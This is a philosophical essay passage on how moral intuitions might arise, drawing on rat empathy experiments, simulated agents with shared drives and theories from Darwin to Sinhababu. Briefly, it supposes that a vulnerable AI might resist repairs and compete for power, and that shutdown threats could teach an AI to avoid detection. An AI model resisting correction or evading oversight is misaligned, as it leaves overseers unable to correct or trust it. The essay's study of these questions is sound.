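Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) reported a more controlled version in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*. A rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, and one was twice as hard to press. Once the experimenters knew which lever the rat preferred, they wired it so that each press also shocked a rat in the next compartment for one second through the floor. Nine of the 24 rats cut their use of the preferred lever by between 25% and 80%, more than chance would explain. The others carried on much as before. They were able to change, since they switched levers readily when the experimenters offered them more pellets.

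The rats still shifted away from the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but not when it gave three. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later study by Hess and colleagues that required a greater sacrifice, because the harmless lever gave no food. Female rats in that study tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement's group had found no difference between the sexes.

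When the neighbour got the same shocks at times unrelated to the lever, rats did not change their preference, so general upset at a suffering neighbour can't explain the result. Rats also spared strangers from other cages about as much as they spared their cagemates, so the aversion isn't limited to kin or even to familiar animals. Prior pain mattered too. The experimenters had given these rats four shocks each before the test, and of 14 other rats that got no shocks beforehand, only two later avoided hurting their neighbour. A system that learned from its own injuries that damage is bad, and then came to treat others' injuries as bad too, would show the same pattern.

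The rat could also be avoiding the lever to relieve its own distress. A neighbour's squeals may revive the memory of its own shocks, so it avoids the lever that causes them. The random shocks don't rule this out, because no choice of lever would have stopped them. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another's, reduced the rats' avoidance of the harmful lever. That suggests the aversion uses the rat's own pain system, but it doesn't show whose pain the rat is trying to prevent. In Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*, the group's leader, Christian Keysers, says the researchers don't know whether the motive was selfish or altruistic, and adds that people's motives for good deeds are often just as unclear.

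Rats will also act to help each other. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube, once a day for 12 days. Nobody taught the free rat to open the door, and learning took about a week. By the end, 23 of 30 rats were opening it reliably within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control conditions, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty with a second, untrapped rat behind a screen. In another test, the arena held a second tube with five chocolate chips inside. Free rats opened both tubes equally quickly and left an average of one and a half chips for the companion, though they could have eaten all five.

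Other laboratories have repeated the basic finding. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* calls it reliable but notes that researchers still disagree about its cause. The free rat may just want company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested this by releasing the trapped rat into a separate arena, where the two could not meet. Nine rats kept opening the door over several weeks, but stopped when the tube was empty. Some of this may have been habit, because all nine had already spent 12 days in the original arrangement, where opening the door did bring company. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* supports the habit explanation, since its rats went on opening the box after the trapped rat had gone. But habit is unlikely to explain everything. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before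 trapping anyone, and the rats then opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues leave open whether the free rats were trying to end the trapped rat's distress or their own. They recorded alarm calls in about 15% of their sound samples, and thought this too few for the free rat to be acting just to stop the noise. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Batson devised a better test for people. His participants watched a woman, who was acting, receive what looked like painful shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. Participants who mostly felt upset tended to leave when they could, while those who felt sympathy for her tended to offer to take her place even when leaving was easy.

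The same idea would work with rats if the free rat had an easy way to shut out its companion, such as a lever that lowered a soundproof screen. A rat that wanted only to calm itself should press the lever and leave the other rat in the tube. In the original arena, the free rats could have retreated to the far wall, but they spent their time near the tube, digging and biting at it. That counts slightly against the idea that they only wanted relief, though retreating would not have shut out the sound and smell of their companions.

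Premise 4 is compatible with either answer. It requires that harm to another be aversive to the system, and a rat that finds its neighbour's pain unpleasant meets that requirement whatever its goal. But the answer affects how reliably the aversion would lead to helping. If the rat only wants to relieve its own discomfort, it will help only when helping is the easiest way to do that.

### Agents that share a drive

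Researchers can build a link between one individual's state and another's into simulated agents, and then remove it. Yoshida and Man modelled their simplest experiment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot get any itself. Each has an energy level that is either High or Low. At every step a High level has a one in ten chance of falling to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor can EAT, which makes its own level High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's High. A run ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row.

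As in other homeostatic learners, the Possessor's reward is a fall in its drive. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for a High level and 3.00 for a Low one (the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, numbers that express how desirable each level is). They then compared four conditions. In the first, which they call "none", the Possessor has only its own drive and can't observe the Partner's energy. In the cognitive condition it can observe the Partner's energy, but its drive is still only its own. In the affective condition it can't observe the Partner, but its drive becomes

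D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).

In the full condition it has both the observation and the combined drive.

The table shows the effect of the extra term in a single choice. It gives the expected drives one step later, from two starting points.

| Starting levels | Action | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Combined drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor High, Partner Low | EAT | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
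| Possessor High, Partner Low | PASS | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Both Low | EAT | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Both Low | PASS | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.02 |

When the Possessor is High and passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. Eating would keep it at 0.05. A Possessor with only its own drive therefore does better to eat, even when it has just eaten and the Partner is starving. The Partner's death would end the run, but the reward includes no penalty for that. With the combined drive, passing is clearly better.

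Passing leaves the Possessor about 0.29 worse off and the Partner about 2.94 better off, so for a Possessor that looks one step ahead, passing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. This is Hamilton's rule with the weight in place of relatedness. But relatedness describes which genes will spread over generations, and an animal doesn't need to represent it. The weight is part of the quantity this agent is trying to reduce, so it is the better model of what an individual values.

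In training, as expected from the sums, only Possessors with the combined drive kept their Partners fed. Possessors in the affective condition passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately, because they couldn't tell when the Partner needed it. In the full condition, they passed it mainly when the Partner was Low.

In the next, harder experiment, the agents lived on a line of five squares, with the Partner stuck at one end and the food at the other, so the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy was now a continuous quantity. In one version, Yoshida and Man also removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor trained a decoder to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's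 expression. This is roughly how a person might recognise exhaustion in someone else's face from knowing how his own face looks when he is tired.

| Condition | Mean steps survived, trained decoder | Mean steps survived, untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The cognitive and full conditions have two figures each because the Possessor observed the Partner's expression either directly or after decoding. With direct observation, the trained figures are 356 steps for cognitive empathy and 2,625 for full empathy. A Partner that began at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so Possessors with only cognitive empathy were in effect letting it starve. The gap between them and the coupled agents is far larger than the uncertainty in the figures. The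 difference between affective and full empathy is less certain, because the margins of error overlap with 20 runs in each condition.

Even with an untrained decoder, which turned expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, the Partner lived much longer than it did with no coupling. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and don't fully explain it. Perhaps a random decoder's output still rises and falls with the Partner's energy, so an agent trying to steady that output ends up feeding the Partner. If so, an agent can help another effectively with a very poor idea of how the other is doing, as long as that idea affects its own drive.

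In a third experiment, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Reciprocity was possible because an agent that rescued its partner might need rescuing later. Agents without coupling did not learn to reciprocate. One likely reason is that training discounted future rewards too steeply. An agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward 500 steps away was worth less than 1% of an immediate one.

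These results show what coupling does, but not where it comes from. In the earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man call the coupling term "hypothetical" and say they added it to the reward themselves. The agents learned how to help, but the programmers supplied their reason for helping. The programmers could equally have set the weight to −0.5, and the Possessor would then have learned to keep the Partner hungry. Kin selection could in principle produce a positive weight in animals, but the weight did not evolve in these experiments.

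The simulations also give no evidence that the agents feel anything. The Possessor helps because helping lowers its own drive, which is the rival explanation of the rats' behaviour. It could not look away from the Partner or tamper with its own decoder. If it could have, and if either had been easier than carrying food across the grid, it would have learned from the same reward to do that instead.

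### Reading emotions, and having something to lose

In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably but leaves out affect. Such a machine resembles a human sociopath, who can tell how frightened someone is without minding it. They argued that to protect people, engineers should make robots vulnerable and give them full empathy. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

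The cognitive agents support part of the warning, because they read the Partner's hunger accurately and did not act on it. But they were indifferent rather than cruel. A sociopath is dangerous partly because he has aims that other people's suffering can serve, and the danger of a program that reads emotions likewise depends on its goals.

One worry about the remedy is that a machine with something to lose will look after itself first. It would have reason to compete for power supplies and to resist repairs that might go wrong. Crable mentions a similar risk in a different proposal, in which developers threaten an AI with shutdown whenever it breaks a moral rule. The threat might only teach the AI to avoid detection. The uncoupled Possessor shows the problem on a small scale, since it regulates itself well while the Partner starves. Coupling helps, but the last two rows of the first table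 show that at a weight of 0.5 the Possessor still feeds itself when both agents are Low. It would feed the Partner first only if the weight were greater than 1.

Christov-Moore and colleagues would presumably answer that this is why they want empathy as well as vulnerability. But it isn't clear what the vulnerability adds. A Possessor that needed no food, and whose drive was simply the Partner's drive, would pass food at every useful opportunity and never have to choose between its own needs and the Partner's. It would have no idea what hunger is and would only be acting on a number its designers gave it, but the same is true of the coupled Possessor, whose weight of 0.5 also came from its designers.

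Vulnerability might matter more for learning. The Possessor could decode the Partner's expression only because it could practise on its own energy level and expression, and most of the rats that spared their neighbours had been shocked themselves. A machine with no needs would have to learn about hunger in some other way, perhaps from labelled examples. Even the coupled Possessor learned only how low the Partner's energy was. It would bring food just as readily to a Partner that had got into trouble by robbing a third agent, and its drive would be no higher if somebody were to blame for the Partner's hunger.

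## What turns a social preference into a moral intuition

A boy who won't hit his sister because he hates to hear her cry has a social preference, and it need not bother him if a cousin hits her out of earshot. If he finds hitting her wrong, he will object to what the cousin did too. He may also reproach himself if he loses his temper and hits her, even though that was what he most wanted to do at the time. The rats that gave up a lever to spare their neighbours showed neither reaction.

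In the last step of the staged argument, evaluations only become quicker and broader. This doesn't explain how a social preference becomes a moral intuition, because a person can dislike coriander instantly and in every dish without finding it wrong. Something else has to be added, and writers on the origins of morality disagree about whether it is a feeling, a thought, or something that requires language and shared rules.

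### Remembering what one did

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. The Darwin Correspondence Project quotes an early notebook in which he described these instincts as a sympathy so active that the animal "forgets itself" and helps others to its own detriment.

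Intellect matters because of memory. A social animal always feels some sympathy for its companions, whereas hunger, fear and the desire for revenge come and go. The animal acts on its strongest impulse at the moment, which is often a selfish one. If it has a good memory, it can't help recalling later what it did. By then the hunger has passed and is hard to imagine vividly, but the sympathy is still there, so the animal feels the dissatisfaction that follows any thwarted instinct. The first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871) already identifies this dissatisfaction with conscience.

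Darwin illustrates the idea with swallows, which often desert their late broods in autumn. While a mother is on the nest, her attachment to the chicks is probably stronger than her urge to migrate. But the urge persists all day, and she leaves at a moment when the chicks are out of sight. Darwin suggests that at the end of the journey, when the urge has gone, she would feel an agony of remorse if her mind were so active that she couldn't stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger.

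On Darwin's account, comparing past impulses with present ones turns a social preference into a moral intuition. This comparison is a kind of thought, but it works on feelings and produces a feeling. Language later lets members of a group tell each other how they ought to behave. Habit then makes the response so immediate that a hungry man doesn't even think of stealing. Darwin would presumably count the first pang of self-reproach as the first moral intuition, because he defines a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them.

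Duration seems the wrong thing to compare. Suppose a miser gives money to a beggar in a moment of pity and regrets it every day for a year. His avarice has outlasted his kindness, so on Darwin's account he would feel that he ought to have kept the money. Darwin could answer that avarice is not a social instinct. But then whether an instinct is social matters more than how long it lasts, and he still has to explain why being social gives it authority. He may not have thought there was much to explain. He says that "ought" seems to express only "the consciousness of the existence of a rule of conduct", and that people also say a pointer dog ought to point.

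A machine could make the comparison without feeling miserable. If an agent whose drive included its partner's hunger stored its past choices and rescored them when its own energy was high, it would give low scores to the choices that had let its partner starve. This would be a functional version of regret, and it might change what the agent did next.

### Reasons, requirements and shared rules

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that human morality grew out of the sympathy and reciprocity he saw in apes. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in 2006 that morality began with a new capacity to question one's reasons for acting. On her account, a chimpanzee that wants to hit a rival acts on that desire or a stronger one, while a person can notice that she wants to hit her rival because he insulted her, and ask whether the insult is a good reason to hit him. Korsgaard therefore considers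 an animal's kind impulse no more moral than a cruel one if the animal can't question it.

Korsgaard requires a person to be able to ask whether her reaction has a good reason, but not to ask every time. Her account can therefore include the recoil from torture, which nobody stops to question. Darwin similarly held that a man who leaps into a torrent to save a stranger acts morally even though he acts too fast to reflect, while a Newfoundland dog that drags a child from the water does not, because only the man is a moral being. The man can later examine why he jumped and decide whether to do so again. Jones likewise thought people with hypnotic disgust should withdraw their verdict on learning where it came from. Korsgaard could count a recoil as a moral intuition if the creature would give it up on finding that it rested on a bad reason.

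The philosopher Richard Joyce, also writing in 2006, thinks the missing element is the concept of a requirement that holds whatever one wants. He imagines a community whose members never kill or steal because they have no desire to. He says they have inhibitions but no idea of a prohibition. If one of them started to enjoy killing, the others might be frightened or sad, but they could not think that he was doing something he must not do. The community would have its first moral intuition when someone immediately thought that he mustn't kill, and didn't accept his enjoyment as an excuse. Joyce connects such concepts closely with language, so he would not attribute them to a rat or a baby.

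Rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who eats soup with her fingers breaks the rules even if she finds them silly. Joyce adds that people think of moral requirements as having an authority that a person can't dismiss just by finding them silly. This authority is hard to define, and Joyce himself doubts that anything really has it. His doubt doesn't count against his account of the concept, because people can believe in such authority even if they are mistaken.

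Philip Kitcher and Michael Tomasello look to relations between individuals for what turns a social preference into a moral intuition. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes Kitcher's description of a chimpanzee holding a leafy branch beside an ally. It seems about to strip off the leaves and eat, hesitates, then thrusts a small bunch towards its ally with its face turned away. Kitcher thinks our ancestors also had real concern for each other that often gave way to selfishness. In his account, they improved on this by agreeing on rules and learning to follow them against their inclinations, a capacity he calls normative guidance. At first they may have obeyed mainly from fear of punishment. Kitcher could place the first moral intuition at the point where somebody felt moved to follow a shared rule without having to think about the penalty.

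Tomasello, a psychologist, starts with early humans who had to find food together. Hunting partners came to share an idea of what each role required, whoever filled it. A hunter who let his partner down could expect a protest that he would see as fair. Larger groups later turned such expectations into norms for everyone. On this view, the first moral intuition might have been a hunter's immediate sense that he owed his partner half the meat.

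Shared norms can't fully explain what turns a social preference into a moral intuition. The first person in a slave-owning town to find slavery wrong has an intuition that goes against the town's norms. Kitcher and Tomasello can reply that she learned to judge conduct by living under norms and has now applied that skill to one of them. Shared norms would then be necessary for developing moral intuitions but not part of what makes an intuition moral. Norms also cover much that isn't moral, such as the rules of games. Tomasello and his colleagues found that three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a simple game incorrectly.

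### Moral rules and conventions

The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed a way to tell moral judgements from judgements about other rules. An experimenter tells a child about a pupil who hits a classmate and another who comes to school in pyjamas, and the child says both acts are wrong. The experimenter then asks whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with different rules. Children typically say the pyjamas would then be fine but the hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts. They also tend to consider hitting more serious. Turiel concluded that even young children distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, justice and rights, from conventions, which depend on authority and local agreement. If he is right, young children have something like Joyce's concept of a requirement.

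Research elsewhere made the pattern look less universal. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. Many of them thought it wrong for a widow to eat fish, and did not think people could change the rule by agreement. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people believed eating the fish would cause real harm, including to the dead husband's spirit, so they might be applying the same moral principles to different beliefs about the world.

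Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed people in Brazil and the United States about harmless offences, partly to settle this question. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Well-off students mostly treated such acts as matters of convention or personal choice, while poorer participants more often said the acts were wrong everywhere, even when they couldn't name a victim.

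The pattern can also fail in the opposite direction. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and their colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Respondents were much more willing to accept the whipping if it took place 300 years ago, when it was common practice, although it hurt just as much. Shaun Nichols found that people judged a dinner guest's spitting in his water before drinking it somewhat like a moral offense, saying it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Nichols thinks a rule gets this status when a strong feeling, in this case disgust, backs it.

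Nichols's result supports the view that feeling helps make human rules seem independent of authority. It is also a reason not to define moral judgement by Turiel's pattern, since spitting in one's own glass is hardly a moral offence. The pattern is still useful evidence that someone distinguishes what is wrong from what is merely against the rules.

### A robot that expects to be shamed

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) describe how a robot could acquire morality from its own experience, without a list of laws from its designers, in *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*. In their basic situation, the robot watches one agent hit another, and the victim cries out. They want the robot to feel something suitable, such as anger or compassion, work out who was responsible, and perhaps step in. They describe seven competences it would need.

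1. It has internal variables and simulated hormones, which give it a basis for judging what is good or bad for itself.
2. It develops its values gradually, by living among people, somewhat as a child does.
3. It has social emotions and can read other agents' emotions from their faces, voices and movements.
4. It learns by watching. If the victim cries out, the robot lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as if it had done the hitting itself, and it may also think worse of the attacker.
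5. It perceives causes. People see pursuit and malice even in films of moving triangles and circles, so the way things move may help a robot to work out who did what to whom.
6. It remembers which actions led to which outcomes, so that it can start from an outcome it wants and look for an action that would produce it.
7. It infers other agents' goals from their behaviour, and so can tell help from hindrance. Babies of six and ten months already prefer a figure that pushes a climber up a hill to one that pushes it down.

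Much of this goes beyond the agents in the previous section, whose drives did not depend on blame. The robot can tell whether a neighbour fell over or was pushed.

Its emotions are points in a space with four dimensions. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, relief follows when something bad fails to happen, and frustration follows when something good fails to happen. Each has a strength of zero or more, and a single number, the valence V, sums them up:

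V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

The paper's notation lists the four in an order that would give frustration a plus sign, but its text makes the intended signs clear. If a robot's hope of reaching a charger is 0.6 and its fear that somebody will push it away is 0.2, its valence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. After an event, the new valence is the valence of what happened minus the valence of what the robot expected. If it expected a scolding with a valence of −0.5 and nobody scolded it, the result is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, which is relief.

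Balkenius and colleagues then treat shame as the social counterpart of fear. In their account, shame is the expectation of social punishment, such as contempt or ridicule, and pride is the expectation of admiration or praise.

Shame is more than fear of other people's reactions, though that fear is certainly part of it, and Darwin too thought that shame related almost entirely to the judgement of others. A smuggler approaching customs may dread the officers' contempt and be ashamed of nothing. A man who lives alone may be ashamed of having read his late father's private letters, though nobody will ever know. Someone who equates shame with expecting contempt could reply that the man still expects it because people have found him out in the past. That may be how he learned to feel shame. But a robot that learned well would soon learn that acts nobody sees bring no punishment, and its "shame"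 about them would fade.

The formula has a related problem with praise. According to Balkenius and colleagues, someone who receives more praise than she expected or deserved may feel embarrassed, which they class as a negative emotion. But if she expected praise worth 0.5 and got praise worth 1, the formula gives +0.5. Undeserved praise embarrasses her because she thinks she hasn't earned it, and the formula has no term for what she deserves, only for what she expects. Shame seems to need the same missing term to distinguish the man with the letters, who thinks he would deserve contempt, from the smuggler, who expects it.

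The designers also admit that their robot has no language and could hardly learn why a community is outraged when somebody flies a flag upside down. It would also absorb the values of whoever raised it, good or bad. They still call it a true moral agent within the scope of its experience, because its judgements would come from its own valuations. This seems too generous for the robot they describe. It could learn that hitting makes others cry out and that onlookers disapprove, and still have no idea that the onlookers might be mistaken.

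### Evolving the agent instead

Gudmunsen raises a different difficulty for designed robots. On this account, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Designers can perhaps give a robot the right responses, but its actions then originate in the designers' choices, which undermines its autonomy. Humans avoid this problem because their actions originate in evolution, which is not an agent. Gudmunsen concludes that the most promising way to get an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve in a simulated world.

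The world would need simple physics and an environment varied enough to keep evolution going. Designers would generate many such worlds automatically and choose one at random, since choosing the most promising would be interference. Gudmunsen expects the organisms to pass through stages that resemble bees, chimpanzees and humans. Bees help their hives by instinct. Chimpanzees have emotions that vary with the situation and some grasp of what others want, so they can respond to cheating and injury in different ways. Humans also have moral concepts, which let them follow a rule even when they feel no moral emotion. Feeling is therefore important in the history of human morality, but it isn't part of every moral response. Gudmunsen also doesn't think that a moral agent has to be conscious.

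In a simulation called Avida, digital organisms that could help those with similar genomes did better than organisms that helped everyone. Researchers had added helping to the list of possible mutations, though, so this modest result still depended on a designer. Gudmunsen also assumes that cooperation will be an advantage in almost any complex world. But the simulated robots hardly ever helped random partners, which suggests that the advantage depends more on who meets whom than on how complex the world is. The human stage is the least certain, since conceptual language has evolved only once. One suggested shortcut is to attach a language model to an artificial chimpanzee, so that the model supplies concepts from human writing.

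Evolution may not leave an agent any freer than design does. A woman whose tenderness towards babies comes from natural selection did not choose it, and it would be no less her own if a benevolent engineer had arranged the same genes. Whether an agent has moral intuitions depends more on its capacities than on where they came from. If a designed robot and an evolved one both immediately find cruelty wrong, and both can revise that judgment for good reasons, it would be strange to say that only the evolved one has an intuition.

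### A robot that leaves a battery alone

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, spend the night in a depot with no working charger. A is low on energy and could drain some of B's charge through a cable, but refuses. Whether the refusal is moral depends on why A refuses.

In the simplest version, A's drive includes half of B's drive. In this example, both have a set point of 10, and each one's own drive is its squared distance from that point. If A is at level 6, draining 2 units from B would reduce A's own drive by 12. If B is at level 4, losing 2 units would raise its drive by 28, half of which is 14, so A refuses. But if B is at level 6, its drive would rise by only 20, half of which is 10, so A plugs in the cable. A therefore has a preference against draining B that it will set aside for a large enough gain.

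| Why A refuses | Who could call the refusal moral | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Its drive includes half of B's | Gudmunsen, but only at the level of a bee | The refusal fits a moral reason, helping others at some cost to oneself |
| It once drained B, and remembering this is unpleasant now that its own need has passed | Darwin | It compares its past acts and disapproves of one |
| It expects the other robots to treat it with contempt | Balkenius and colleagues, if it has the other competences too | Its aversion is a social emotion that it learned from others |
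| It asked whether its low battery was a good reason to take B's charge, and decided that it was not | Korsgaard | It assessed its own motive |
| It judges that no robot may do this, whatever that robot wants | Joyce | It has the concept of a requirement |
| The robots hold one another to a rule, and A accepts complaints when it breaks the rule | Kitcher and Tomasello | A shared norm guides and corrects its preferences |

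Darwin and Kitcher differ most over A, the robot that expects contempt. Darwin says that a man who has no sympathy and is restrained only by fear of punishment is essentially bad. Kitcher could be more lenient, because he thinks obedience to rules may have begun in fear, but he would want to see whether A came to follow the rule for other reasons.

Turiel's questions help distinguish some of these robots. Suppose the dispatcher announces that draining is allowed tonight. The robot that feared contempt may drain B, while the robot with the combined drive still refuses if B is at level 4. That doesn't make its refusal a moral judgement, because preferences can also be independent of authority. Someone who hates coriander still hates it when a host gives them permission to eat it. It would be better to ask A whether a third robot, which cares nothing for B, would do wrong by draining B in another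 depot. A could answer only if it can consider conduct apart from its own drive.

These refusals are not intuitions if A reasons its way to them afresh each night. Korsgaard's robot might have settled the question last week. It would now refuse as soon as it saw the cable, but would reconsider if B offered to share its charge. Korsgaard could then treat the immediate refusal as a moral intuition, whether or not A felt anything. On Darwin's account, however, a robot that never felt uneasy about what it had done would have no conscience.

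## Whether intuitions with this origin could be justified

A robot might immediately refuse to drain its neighbour's battery, be ready to revise that verdict for good reasons, and still be mistaken. Its word "wrong" might not even be about wrongness. We can ask what gives the word its meaning, and separately ask what reason the robot has to trust its intuitions about which acts are wrong. Similarly, a man can know what "haunted" means and have no reason to trust his feeling that the attic is haunted.

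### How "good" could come to mean more than "restores my energy"

Suppose that robots A and B at first call something good only if it restores the speaker's own energy. Both are low on energy, and only one charge is left. A says it would be good if A took it, and B says it would not be. Both are right, even though they seem to disagree, because each is talking about its own battery. In the same way, two people on the telephone can both be right when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here".

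A word's meaning can change, as it did with "broadcast", once a farmers' word for scattering seed. The robots might begin to use "good" to settle what both of them will do, to criticise each other and to answer criticism. A could then say that taking the charge would restore its energy but would not be good, because B would fail without the charge. That would be a contradiction if "good" still meant "restores my energy", but it plainly isn't one. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore similarly argued that, for any natural property, people can always sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good.

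Moore's point doesn't rule out that "good" refers to a natural property, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O. Richard Boyd proposed that moral words refer to whatever natural property causally regulates their use. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen, 2018) describes an Earth where a property such as maximising net happiness regulates how people use "good", and a Moral Twin Earth where people call an option good if they can will it as a universal law, and resent those who choose options that fail this test. The word guides deliberation and feeling in the same way in both places, but on Boyd's theory it refers to different properties. An Earthling who calls an act good and a Twin Earthling who denies it could therefore both be right.

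Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a liquid that looked like water but had a different chemical composition, visitors from Earth would stop arguing about whether it was really water once chemists had tested it. They would say that the two planets used the word differently. Few people would settle an argument about killing an innocent person that way.

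Two kinds of robot, one that breaks down in the heat and another that breaks down in the cold, could share a warehouse. Suppose "good" originally meant "cools me" to the first kind and "warms me" to the second. If it still means only that, their interests conflict over whether to open the window, but they don't disagree. But if both kinds now use "good" to decide what everyone in the warehouse should do, and blame robots that ignore the decision, then on Horgan and Timmons's view they really disagree. They share the word because it has the same role in both groups, although different needs shaped how each group applies it.

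The argument relies on an intuition about meaning. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk this intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Väyrynen instead replies that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the argument because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. Roughly, a word refers to a property only if what people say using the word tends to become truer of that property over time. A habit of saying "good" whenever cool air comes in would not be enough to make "good" refer to cooling.

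Other moral words may be easier to share. Sean Holland extended the Twin Earth argument to theories that compare moral properties to colours, on which something's goodness depends on how certain beings respond to it. Gert (2006) argues in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* that the extension fails for more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, and that a moral theory could use these as building blocks. The warehouse example makes this attractive, because both kinds of robot can accept that heat harms one kind and cold harms the other. They could agree about what harm is and argue only about whose harm should decide the matter.

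However, if "good" refers to the same thing in every community, then when communities disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and each has to ask whether its own verdicts merely reflect its needs. If the word instead referred in each community to whatever drove its use there, each would be right most of the time with little effort.

### What a feeling creature might know directly

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that experience itself can give a creature one moral belief it has reason to trust. His argument is roughly as follows.

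1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is in error.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is widespread too.
3. When error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
4. Looking inward at what an experience is like is a reliable process, and it shows that pleasure is good.
5. No other process reliably shows that anything is good or right.
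6. So people should believe that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, along with whatever follows from this, and give up their other moral beliefs.

To support premise 2, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Characters in the poem seek vengeance for much smaller offences, but nobody seeks to avenge the women, and the hangings are part of a happy ending. He expects the objection that such disagreements come from different factual beliefs, but he thinks the influence often runs the other way, as when people who already want to subordinate a group readily believe that its members are less intelligent.

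Premise 4 compares pleasure with colour. Someone looking at a lemon can attend to her experience of yellow and notice that it is bright. Sinhababu thinks someone having a pleasant experience can attend to it in the same way and notice that it is good. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu makes a similar comparison with noticing that an experience of sound has volume.

If Sinhababu is right, a creature that feels pleasure can find its goodness in the experience. Functional valence could not provide this direct evidence. A homeostatic learner can read its own memory and accurately report that the last meal earned a reward of 12. But its programmers could have recorded the same meal as a loss of −12 and designed the system to minimize losses, and it would have behaved the same way. The number therefore doesn't show that the meal was good. A philosophical Vulcan would also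 lack this evidence, since none of its experiences feel good. This point is separate from the claim that only a sufferer understands suffering, because a system could understand that pleasure is good and still have no direct evidence for it.

The argument from introspection gives much less support to the later steps of the staged argument. A creature can learn about the pleasure of eating through introspection, but not about the value of kin or of returned favours. Sinhababu could still hold that hurting one's sister is bad because it causes her pain, but he would have to give up the belief that hurting her is worse in itself than hurting a stranger equally badly.

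Even at the earlier step, a creature that introspects may discover only that its pleasure is good *for it*. Sinhababu answers that another person's pleasure is good if it is exactly the same as mine, just as another person's experience of yellow is bright if it is exactly the same as mine. An egoist can accept this, agreeing that a stranger's pleasure is good for the stranger as his own is good for him, and still ask why he should do anything about it.

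Sinhababu tries to show that pleasure has moral value, not just value for the person who feels it. He analyses a morally good state of affairs as one that hope and delight represent accurately. He proposes that feelings represent things by sharing their pleasantness or unpleasantness, somewhat as feeling sad for a sad friend represents how she feels. On this view, horror at a war is accurate because horror and the suffering the war causes are both unpleasant. Delight and pleasure are both pleasant, so delight represents pleasure accurately, and pleasure is morally good. Sinhababu leaves his account of representation for another occasion, but it needs a defence, because envy and toothache are both unpleasant and envy doesn't represent toothache.

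Another objection is that introspection may detect pleasure without detecting goodness. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a well-known sceptic about introspection, accepts that people can tell whether they are in serious pain, but knowing that an experience *feels* good may just be knowing that it is pleasant. Joe Carlsmith argues that philosophers who think the value of pleasure is a further property, irreducible to anything natural, would not gain access to that property through direct acquaintance with pleasure. Sinhababu avoids this objection by holding that goodness is identical to pleasure, as water is to H2O. But people don't discover that water is H2O by drinking it, and Sinhababu accepts that such an identity doesn't guarantee that someone who detects pleasure can also detect goodness. He appeals to philosophers who say they find the value of pleasure evident when they experience it.

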